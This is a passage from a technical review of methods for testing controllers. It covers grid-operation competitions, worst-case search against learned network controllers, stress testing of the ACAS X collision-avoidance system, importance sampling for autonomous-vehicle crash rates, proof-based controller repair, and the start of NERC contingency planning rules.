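In 2020, agents that used learning had a clear advantage on the robustness track. The best agent built only from rules and simulation came fifth with 41.38 points, 18 points behind the winner, and the organisers' own rule-based agent scored about 25. The gap almost disappeared on the competition's other track, which tested unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy without an opponent. The winner scored 51.06 and the runner-up 49.32. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the runner-up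 as a simple expert system that simulated a fixed set of 200 switching actions. All of the leading learned agents also simulated their proposed actions before taking one, so their scores reflect both the learned policy and the simulation.

Later results favour search and engineering. Zetto and colleagues' tree search did about as well without a learned policy or value estimate to guide it (7,220 of 8,064 steps) as with its original guidance (7,250), and the version without them needed less training. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physical rules than in learning. LJN, which outlasted the physics-informed agent, combines switching, optimisation and hand-written rules, though the 2023 winner it is based on also used PPO.

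The existing optimiser completed only 70 of the 764 weeks on its own, fewer than doing nothing, and 485 of its failures came from generation changes that the plants could not carry out. It was the most valuable part of the rollout controller, because the controller checked each proposal in a simulation before using it.

A week can reasonably be called hard if an agent that does nothing fails to complete it. Doing nothing completed 152 of the 764 weeks, leaving 612 hard ones. The rollout controller completed at least 554 of these, or more than 90 per cent, though it faced very few attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had tried learned components in earlier versions. A model that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve results, the best learned ranking of actions only matched the hand-written cost function, and a policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than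 before.

They also trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive an outage 40 to 200 steps ahead, or roughly 3 to 17 hours. When the classifiers compared actions in the same state, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.57 to 0.61. This area is the probability that a classifier ranks a surviving case above a failing one, and guessing gives 0.5. Lehna and colleagues had more success over short periods, with a classifier that separated failure 5 to 25 minutes ahead from survival with 87 per cent accuracy on data split evenly between the two. That close to failure, the overloads are often visible and little time remains to act. Choosing an action for its effect many hours later is harder, but that is where a learned model would add most to a ten-minute simulation.

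Krame Kadurha and colleagues say their negative result applies only to the models, features and labels they tried. None of these studies tests a strong learned agent and a strong optimiser on the same forced outages with the same computing time, so it is still unknown which performs better on the hardest episodes.

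## Searching for a controller's worst conditions: data networks and aircraft

The opponents in the grid competitions picked their outages largely at random from a short list. A tester can find more failures in the same number of runs by using a search program that chooses each new set of conditions based on the controller's earlier responses, moving towards failure. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents such a program, REGUARD, for learned controllers in data networks.

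### Congestion control and the case of Sage

A computer sending a file over the internet has no direct information about how much the slowest link on the path can carry. If it sends too fast, packets queue at that link and some get lost, while sending too slowly leaves capacity unused. A congestion controller sets the pace from the delays, losses and acknowledgements it observes, usually by adjusting the congestion window, a cap on the data sent but not yet acknowledged. Some hand-designed controllers, such as Cubic, treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down. BBR instead estimates the link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time, and sets its rate from those two figures, as Chen, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *CCLab* (2026).

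Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, trained the controller Sage by reinforcement learning on recorded runs of existing controllers, good and bad. They report that it performs better overall than its predecessors but do not claim it is optimal. Sage also did well in Hè and colleagues' figures for ordinary traffic, which came from American and intercontinental internet paths and mobile networks in New York. Its average score was only 1.7 per cent below that of the best hand-designed controller.

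Such traffic can be undemanding. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) criticises an earlier test of another learned controller, Orca, because it is unclear whether the traffic met any congestion. Hè and colleagues found that, on a fast link with intermittent packet loss, BBR kept the link nearly full, while Sage cut its sending rate sharply when packets were lost and had 94 per cent lower throughput.

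Sage also recovered slowly from sudden drops in capacity. When a link fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took over nine seconds to bring it back to half its original size, while BBR took 50 milliseconds. This comparison makes BBR look better than it was while the link was slow, because 5 megabits per second carries only about 430 packets a second and BBR's window averaged over 1,000. Sage's slow recovery after capacity returned is better evidence against it. BBR's window was above 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

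### Why the search maximises a gap

The obvious thing for a search to look for is the controller's lowest score. But that leads it to broken links, on which no controller could do well. Hè and colleagues instead maximise regret, the gap between the controller's score and the best attainable score under the same conditions. Two made-up conditions on a link of 100 megabits per second show the difference:

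| Condition | Controller tested | Best attainable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link loses a third of all packets | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Link loses an occasional packet | 6 | 95 | 89 |

A search for the lowest throughput finds the broken link, where even a perfect controller would gain only 1 megabit per second. If the search instead looks for the largest gap between the controller's throughput and a perfect controller's, it finds the link with occasional losses, where the controller misses almost all the throughput it could have achieved.

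In practice, nobody can calculate the best attainable score for a controller in a running network, so Hè and colleagues mostly use the best score among a few existing controllers instead. This comparison can miss a weakness that all the controllers share. For example, every agent failed in nine weeks of the 2020 grid competition, so comparing the agents would show little or no gap in those weeks, although the organisers thought most of them were solvable.

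### The search and its bound

A condition in REGUARD is a whole sequence, e = (u₀, u₁, …, uₜ, …), where uₜ sets the bandwidth, packet loss and delay of the link for one short interval. The operator limits the sequences to realistic ones, for example by capping the loss rate or how fast the bandwidth may change. The quantity to maximise is

R(e) = J(best; e) − J(controller; e)

where J is the expected total reward over the sequence. For Sage, the reward in each interval is 0.60 times the share of capacity used, plus 0.25 times the ratio of the shortest round-trip time to the current one, minus 0.15 times a measure of loss.

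The search program is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. At each interval it observes the state of the network and chooses the next uₜ. An emulator applies that choice simultaneously to four separate copies of the link, one running Sage and the others running the hand-designed controllers BBR, Cubic and NewReno. The search program's reward is the performance gap between Sage and the best of the other three, so over many runs it learns to produce sequences that make this gap large.

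Hè and colleagues prove a bound on how far the sequence they find, ẽ, can be from the true worst one, e\*. Let R̂ be the gap to the reference controllers, which is what the search measures. Let δ(e) be the amount by which the best reference falls short of the best attainable, and let ε be the amount by which R̂(ẽ) falls short of the largest R̂. Then

R(ẽ) ≥ R̂(ẽ) ≥ R̂(e\*) − ε ≥ R(e\*) − δ(e\*) − ε

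The first step holds because a weaker reference can only shrink the gap. The next follows from the definition of ε, and the last from the definition of δ.

The bound is weak when either of its two error terms is large. Suppose the only reference in the example above is another loss-averse controller, which reaches 3 megabits per second on the broken link and 6.5 on the link with occasional losses. The measured gaps are then 1 and 0.5, so even a perfect search returns the broken link. Here ε is 0 and δ is 88.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the returned case has a true gap of at least 0.5. Its true gap is 1, while the true gap in the worst case is 89.

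Hè and colleagues report no values for ε or δ, and they concede that the theorem does not show that their search program comes within any particular ε. Their results do show that the worst gap is at least as large as the one they measured, apart from random variation between runs. Unlike the exact solver for dispatch networks, the search gives no usable upper bound on that gap.

### Results for three controllers

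Besides Sage, Hè and colleagues tested Park, which assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds, and Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality for each piece of a streamed video. The table gives the mean gap to the reference. Pensieve's gap is on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Best rival search | REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
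| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |
| Pensieve (log scale) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |

Sage's gap of 63.8 per cent is in the combined reward, which covers both throughput and delay. A controller that loses 94 per cent of its throughput can still earn the part of the reward for short delays, so its score falls by only about two thirds.

Park's failure is the easiest to accept as a real defect. In the conditions that REGUARD found, Park sent 76 per cent of all jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of the decisions. In ordinary conditions, it sent that slow server 5.6 per cent of jobs. A simple rule that sends each job to the server that would finish it soonest avoids the problem.

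Pensieve's very large gap is less convincing. Its reference is calculated using the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video, information no real controller has. In one case from the search, the link carried 1 kilobit per second. Pensieve requested video at 4,300 kilobits per second and the reference requested 300, so one second of video would take about 72 minutes to download at Pensieve's choice and five minutes at the reference's. A viewer would have given up either way, but the difference still counts as avoidable loss in the objective. When the penalty has no maximum, as with stalling time here, searching for the largest gap can lead back to hopeless conditions unless the operator's limits exclude them.

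### Rules that correct the controller

REGUARD also uses the conditions found in the search to protect the controller while it runs. It compares the controller's actions with those of the reference that did better, and labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A learning program then turns the labels into short rules about quantities the controller already measures. For instance, if losses have just surged but delay is low and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth of normal values, Sage should push harder. When a rule applies, the system shifts Sage's action by a small fixed step. Otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged. Hè and colleagues then repeat the search against the protected controller and learn a new set of rules from all the cases so far.

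After three such rounds, the mean gap the search could find had fallen to 3.8 per cent for Sage, 2.4 per cent for Park and 1.24 on Pensieve's scale. Park's gap started at 33.5 per cent in this experiment and 43.5 per cent in the main one, and the paper does not explain the difference. The first round of rules also reduced the gap in ordinary conditions, by 19 to 36 per cent, whereas retraining Sage made its ordinary gap up to 15 times as large. Retraining does not always worsen ordinary performance this much. Chen and colleagues trained Orca on adversarial conditions and raised its use of capacity under such conditions from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent, with a change of less than 1 per cent in ordinary ones.

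The small gaps after three rounds were measured with the same search that supplied the rules, so conditions found by other search methods are a fairer test. On two such sets, the rules removed 90 and 99 per cent of Sage's gap. But on a set from a method called Indago, they removed only 22 per cent of Pensieve's gap and 36 per cent of Park's.

Hè and colleagues also tested Sage alone on the link and left sharing with other traffic to future work. Yen and colleagues had already shown how much sharing matters for hand-designed controllers. On an unshared link, Vegas, which slows down when delays grow, was the best or within 10 per cent of the best in 39 per cent of their tests, the highest rate of the seven controllers compared. When the controllers had to share the link fairly with Cubic, Vegas reached that standard in only 0.6 per cent of tests. A rule that makes Sage send data more aggressively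 could therefore improve Sage's score while worsening service for other users.

These results also do not show that learned controllers are less robust than hand-designed ones. Hè and colleagues searched for conditions in which Sage does badly but did not do the same for BBR, and they compared Sage with whichever rival did best in each case. An operator who replaced Sage would have to choose one rival and accept its failures too. Chen and colleagues made the comparison more even by training an adversary against each of six controllers, with limits on how abruptly it could vary the bandwidth. Performance fell by 7 and 12 per cent for the two learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, and by 17 to 30 per cent for the four hand-designed ones. They did not test Sage, and they tested BBR only in a separate experiment with corrupted delay measurements, where it also lost more performance than the learned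 controllers.

### The most likely way to fail

Like any search for a maximum, REGUARD ignores how rare a condition is. This matters a great deal for a mature safety system, because almost any system fails if circumstances are strange enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into a driver's lane at the last moment. Its method therefore looks for the most likely path to failure.

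They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the American aviation regulator developed to replace the existing TCAS. Both systems warn pilots roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision and tell them to climb, descend or hold their course. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

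The search treats everything that chance decides in the simulation as a disturbance, xₜ. In these experiments, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction. A statistical model built from American radar data gives each manoeuvre a probability density p(xₜ | sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the encounter at time t. The aim is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, subject to the encounter ending in a near collision

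A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives three kinds of reward:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step
- a bonus at the end if there was a near collision
- minus the closest distance between the aircraft if there was not

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so the program gets a higher reward for likelier paths. The bonus must be large enough that a common but harmless encounter never scores higher than a failure. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure by scoring a narrow miss higher than a wide one.

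Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. They therefore had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing manoeuvres directly. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying the encounter from the start. It explores sequences of seeds with a tree search, the family of methods that Zetto and colleagues used to operate a grid, and outputs the best-scoring encounter for engineers to replay. The method doesn't require knowing how the controller works internally, so it suits learned controllers as well as ordinary software. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to maritime systems.

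### What the search found in ACAS X

The search started from 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

Several failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react, so the pilot who had been told to climb started from below the other aircraft. The most useful result came from encounters with three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working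 on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. Comparing with a reference system, as before, excludes encounters that no system could resolve. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions and found 28 such failures. In the reverse search, they found 39 encounters in which only TCAS failed. Because some of these paths share a starting position, the counts fall to 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS when each position is counted once. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The result agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS.

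The failures specific to ACAS X point to a trade-off in its design. It avoids many unnecessary alerts by warning later than TCAS, but this leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common such encounters are.

### Plausibility, frequency and empty searches

Many of the encounters the search found are unlikely in real flight. In some, the pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it. In another, the aircraft started from positions they might never have reached in practice. The likelihood term is meant to prevent this, but it can only reflect the statistical model behind it. The model gave one encounter, which combined a very tight turn with a steep descent, a density 12 times that of the altitude-crossing case, but Lee and colleagues judged it very unlikely in real operations. They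 also think sudden swerves are rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft.

Changing a controller to handle implausible cases can make it worse in ordinary ones. If ACAS X intervened early enough to guard against every sudden swerve, it would also issue many more unnecessary alerts. Expert review can remove some implausible cases, and tests on real equipment can show whether the simulator is realistic. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes flight tests done partly to check the simulation tools, and an operational evaluation in which ACAS X flew across the United States for nine months.

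When a search finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Lee and colleagues say this about the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no near collision, and their search did find more failures when they gave it more computing time. A search can also concentrate on one kind of failure and overlook others. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible conditions when nobody knows where the failures are. Hè and colleagues' results give this some support, since random sampling was the best of the rival methods for both Sage and Pensieve.

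The number of failures found is a poor measure of safety for other reasons too. According to *DreamTest* (2026), counts for learned agents can be wrong because testers include failures recorded during training, which the finished agent may not repeat, or because they start the search from known failures and count them again. Its remedy is to rerun every case on the final agent and count only new failures.

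Even a correct count does not directly measure how often the controller fails in use. The search found near collisions from 18 per cent of its starting positions. In nearly six million encounters sampled at random from the same statistical model, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.017 per cent, roughly a thousandth of the search's figure. The densities attached to individual failures can help to rank them, but they do not give a failure rate, because each describes a single path and they have no common scale that would turn them into probabilities. A failure rate also depends on how many similar paths end the same way, which testers of road vehicles estimate by sampling.

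## Estimating how often a controller fails: road vehicles

A search such as adaptive stress testing can show that a controller fails, but someone deciding whether to use the controller also needs to know how often it fails. Running it under ordinary conditions and counting the failures gives an estimate, but this takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

Let r be the probability that one run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the tester looks for the largest r that would still produce such a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

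(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation to the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure probability is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. For the ten outage hours without an error in the example of models A and B, the exact limit is 26 per cent and the rule gives 30 per cent. For 1,000 runs without a failure, both give 0.3 per cent.

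### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this calculation to autonomous cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more frequent (77 and 190 per 100 million miles), so a few million miles without one would be enough for those.

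Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts a 50 per cent confidence level for vehicle components. Applying that level to the fleet would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

Even at 95 per cent confidence, a test that allows no deaths will often fail fleets that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74 per cent chance. For a fleet with k times the human death rate, the chance is e^(−3k).

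Once failures occur, the precision of the estimate depends on how many the tester has counted. With x failures, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that margin, which would take the fleet of 100 cars about 400 years.

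In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Another replies that RAND is still right that evidence takes a long time to accumulate if it comes only from accident-free driving. A fleet of that size also normally exists only once the cars are on sale, so most of the evidence would arrive after the decision to sell them. Developers will change the software many times in 14 years, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one unless the changes were harmless.

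Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a more general argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 machines running continuously. Butler and Finelli also rejected the usual workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and establishing that at such low rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

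The mean loss is no easier to estimate when a rare failure dominates it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If its cars crash once every 50 million miles, they do more harm than good. Yet the company has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no crash in 10 million test miles, and its average result would then look excellent.

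### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the test than they are in operation, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws n conditions from q and computes

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

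where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it succeeds. A failure under a condition that the test makes 500 times too common therefore counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is right on average because each condition comes up with probability q(x) and carries the weight p(x)/q(x), so q cancels. This holds for any q that gives some probability to every condition in which the controller can fail.

Suppose another car cuts in closely in one run out of 1,000, and the controller crashes in 2 per cent of those runs and in no others. The crash probability is then 2 in 100,000 per run. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect 10 cut-ins and 0.2 crashes, and would most likely see no crashes. If half the runs include a cut-in instead, the tester sees 5,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, with a margin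 of error of about 20 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs for the same precision.

Now suppose the controller has a second weakness. Low sun on a wet road blinds its camera, and the vehicle crashes in 10 per cent of such runs. The tester believes this condition is harmless and has therefore made it very rare in the test.

| Condition | Share in operation, p | Crashes | Share in test, q | Weight p/q |
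|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 0.001 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Low sun, wet road | 0.001 | 10% | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Everything else | 0.998 | 0% | 0.49999 | about 2 |

The true crash probability is now 12 in 100,000. But there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 test runs will include no crash in low sun, in which case the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value. The margin of error will still look narrow, because the tester calculates it from the same runs. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a single crash in low sun adds 100/10,000 to the estimate, which makes it more than 80 times too high. The estimates would average out to exactly the true value over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the method once will almost certainly get a misleading result.

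The tester can prevent large overestimates by drawing half the runs from ordinary operation, so that no weight exceeds 2. In this example, however, 5,000 ordinary runs would still miss the crashes in low sun about 61 per cent of the time, so the precaution cannot reliably find a rare weakness that nobody suspected.

### A predictor trained on weaker versions

The ideal q depends on where the controller fails, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Let f(x) be the probability of failure under condition x. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when

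q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x)

A condition with a 4 per cent failure rate should therefore be oversampled twice as heavily as one with a 1 per cent rate. A neural network estimates f. Training it on the finished controller would take too long, because that controller hardly ever fails, so it is trained on failures recorded while the controller was still learning. Earlier versions fail far more often, and the method assumes that they fail under similar conditions to the finished one.

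The predictor only has to get the relative risk of different conditions right, because overstating f by the same factor everywhere leaves q unchanged. To draw from q, the program generates ordinary conditions and accepts each one with probability √f(x). This takes little compute, because the program needs only a pass through the network to reject a condition and runs the full simulation only on those it accepts.

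Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the condition was the shape of the track. The humanoid failed if it fell over, and the condition was its starting pose. They measured how many runs it took to find one failure, and how many it took to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability.

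| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, ordinary sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, ordinary sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for the first failure are medians over five controllers. For the humanoid, ordinary sampling would need about 330,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one failure, which is more runs than the developers used to train it. The predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

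The gain was much smaller for estimating the rate (14 and 34 times) than for finding one failure (about 200 and 3,100 times). This is because a search can start with the conditions that look worst and stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to its frequency, including those to which the predictor assigns a low probability.

The researchers also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved at different stages of training. Ordinary sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked, on average, with ordinary sampling. Average reward is a poor guide to this choice because it usually rises steadily with training, while reliability did not. A developer who took the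 last version could therefore have ended up with a less reliable controller.

The method's main weakness, as the low-sun example shows, is that a limited test will often understate the risk if the predictor underrates some conditions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a serious omission would have made their estimates vary wildly. In the low-sun example, though, the estimates agree closely 99 times out of 100 and are all wrong. Their comparison with 5 million ordinary runs for the racing car and 20 million for the humanoid is better evidence against a serious omission, but a developer who could carry out that many runs would not need the predictor.

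### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

A track shape or starting pose is fixed before the run begins. In traffic, danger develops through a sequence of moves by other drivers, and the weight becomes a product over all of them:

weight = Π p(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do next. If the test changed every vehicle's behaviour at every step, the product would vary so much between runs that a few runs would dominate the estimate.

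*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by altering very few of the vehicles' moves. In its simulator, nearly all vehicles behave as drivers do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes a specific hostile move, such as cutting in. If drivers do this with probability 0.001 and the network raises it to 0.1, the run gets a factor of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, when the vehicle makes the move, and 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, when it doesn't. Every unaltered step contributes a factor of 1.

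Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. A run without a crash gets a reward of zero, and a run with a crash gets a penalty equal to the product of two weights, one for the traffic being trained and one for the traffic used to collect the data. The average penalty is the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change, so a higher reward means a more efficient test. Standard training failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from, so they discarded all uncritical moments, which made up 99.8 per cent of the steps in their basic experiment, and trained on the rest.

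That experiment used a simulated car on 400 metres of two-lane highway. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, about 2,100 times the 91,000 needed with the trained traffic. The speed-up was similar on most longer and wider highways and at a busy German roundabout, and about 940-fold for trips of 25 kilometres. The same traffic, without retraining, also sped up tests of a second driving model about a thousandfold.

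Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with the trained traffic as in ordinary simulation, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of that. The weights differ from crash to crash, so the estimate needed about 290 weighted crashes to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones.

More crashes do not necessarily make a better test. In one variant of the training, the network learned from data generated by its own changing policy. The crash rate in the test rose sharply, but the weighted estimate came out too low because the simulated traffic no longer represented all the ways crashes happen as well. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training data with a fixed policy.

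They checked the main result unusually thoroughly, against 234 million ordinary runs. The weighted and ordinary crash rates, breakdowns by type and severity of crash, and distributions of near misses all agreed within the precision of the tests. However, at the reported rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to check the total to within roughly 30 per cent, but leaves few crashes of each type to compare.

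Feng and colleagues then put a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic that its software treated as real. The estimates reached the same 30 per cent precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have taken over 20 million runs on each track, which was too many for a direct check. With so few runs, the result depends heavily on whether the trained traffic covers all the ways the car can crash, and the calculated precision would not show whether any were missing.

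Importance sampling replaces most of the test hours with two assumptions, that p describes operation correctly and that q leaves out no important failure. It therefore does not refute Butler and Finelli. Ordinary simulation also depends on the first assumption, and the second becomes harder to check as failures become rarer.

### Zero crashes and a proof

A proof does not require sampling. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The controllers each had 1,000 simulated runs and collided in 12.2 to 33.4 per cent of them, depending on the controller. The researchers then repaired the controllers and repeated the runs, and none collided.

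A program tries to prove that each controller is safe and repairs it where the proof fails. The controller divides all combinations of distance and relative speed into cells and takes one fixed action in each. From a set of starting states, the program computes boxes that are certain to contain every state the car can pass through up to the next control step, a tenth of a second later. Like bound propagation for dispatch networks, this can overstate what is possible but never understates it. If the boxes stop reaching new states and none includes a collision, the controller is safe for unlimited time. If a box does include a collision, the program searches for a different action in that cell. If it is already too late to brake there, the program searches at an earlier step.

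The repair changed the controllers' output in about 8 per cent of states, whereas retraining similar controllers on the failures changed it in 97 per cent. The repair also raised every controller's average reward. Before the repair, average reward ranked the five controllers in exactly the order of their collision rates, because collisions were frequent and each carried a 2,000-point penalty. Average reward is an adequate measure when failures are this common and the score penalises them.

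By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a collision show only that a controller collides in fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs. A controller that collides once in 500 runs would have a 13 per cent chance of completing all 1,000 without a collision. The certificate rules out collisions from every starting state it covers, however unlikely that state is. It covers about 96 per cent of the region in which the cars are getting closer, are less than 100 metres apart and can still avoid a crash by braking.

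However, the proof assumes that the car ahead never changes speed and that the controller can change the relative speed by up to 100 metres per second every second, about ten times what ordinary tyres allow. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the modelled car needs 4.5 metres to avoid a collision, while a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56. The certificate is sound for the model's equations but does not transfer to a real road, and the zero failures in 1,000 runs come from the same model.

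Samples and proofs disagreed in two other experiments by Kresse and colleagues. In one, a controller steering a small car around obstacles had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the proof failed after three steps. Either the runs had missed a rare collision, or the boxes were too large and included states the car could never reach. The researchers could not tell which, and repaired the controller by changing 39 cells. A tester could investigate by running the controller many more times from the starting states that lead to the suspect boxes.

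In the other experiment, a controller for docking a spacecraft was certified without any repair. It never failed in runs from the certified starting region, but it failed in 4.4 per cent of runs that began on a wider circle around the dock. The certificate was correct, but it did not cover those starting points.

Proofs also require someone to write the hazard as equations. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that formal guarantees are typical for physical hazards. Developers still rely heavily on tests for situations that a car misinterprets or that differ from its training data. The frequency of these situations is also the hardest to estimate.

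### Every rate assumes a distribution

A controller's failure rate depends on the conditions it drives in. If close cut-ins happen in one run out of 200 instead of one in 1,000, the crash probability in the first example rises fivefold, to 1 in 10,000, even though the controller is the same. The tester can calculate this without new runs by replacing p in the weights, provided the records include each run's conditions and the test covered those conditions well. Publishing the failure rate for each condition alongside the total would let operators elsewhere calculate the rate for their own roads.

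The frequencies are least certain for the rare events that matter most. Feng and colleagues took theirs from recorded traffic, in which dangerous manoeuvres are scarce. They call their estimates unbiased because the estimates agree on average with ordinary simulation, but both methods use the same p, so this agreement cannot show whether p matches the road. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a page from CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the work, reports that sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply data for simulations of one of the test tracks. Drivers in other cities may cut in more often or leave smaller gaps. The experiments varied only road layout and moving vehicles, not weather.

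Even the human benchmark depends on whether it includes unreported crashes. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimated 382 with unreported ones included. A company using the higher figure could claim to match human drivers after about half as many crash-free miles.

Zheng and colleagues describe contingencies, such as power grid outages, as "known unknowns", events that engineers can describe at design time without knowing when they will happen or how likely they are. In the neural-network screening study on the 118-bus grid, the probability of each double outage was set to the square of the probability of a single outage. This is correct only if lines fail independently, but storms take out several lines together. If double outages were actually ten times as likely, their share of the total risk would rise from just over half to about 92 per cent.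 Simulating more outages with the same probabilities would not reveal this error.

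## Choosing the events to test, and the Iberian blackout of 2025

An event left out of a test cannot affect the result, however likely it is. Grid engineers follow written rules for choosing which events to include. In North America, the main rules are in NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001), a mandatory standard that requires planners to assess their grid every year, at peak and off-peak load, against eight categories of conditions.

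| Category | Event | May the plan cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None: the intact grid | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a DC link | No |
| P2 | A line section opens without a fault, or a fault hits a busbar or circuit breaker | Depends on the voltage and the equipment |
| P3 | Loss of a generator, time to adjust, loss of another component | No |
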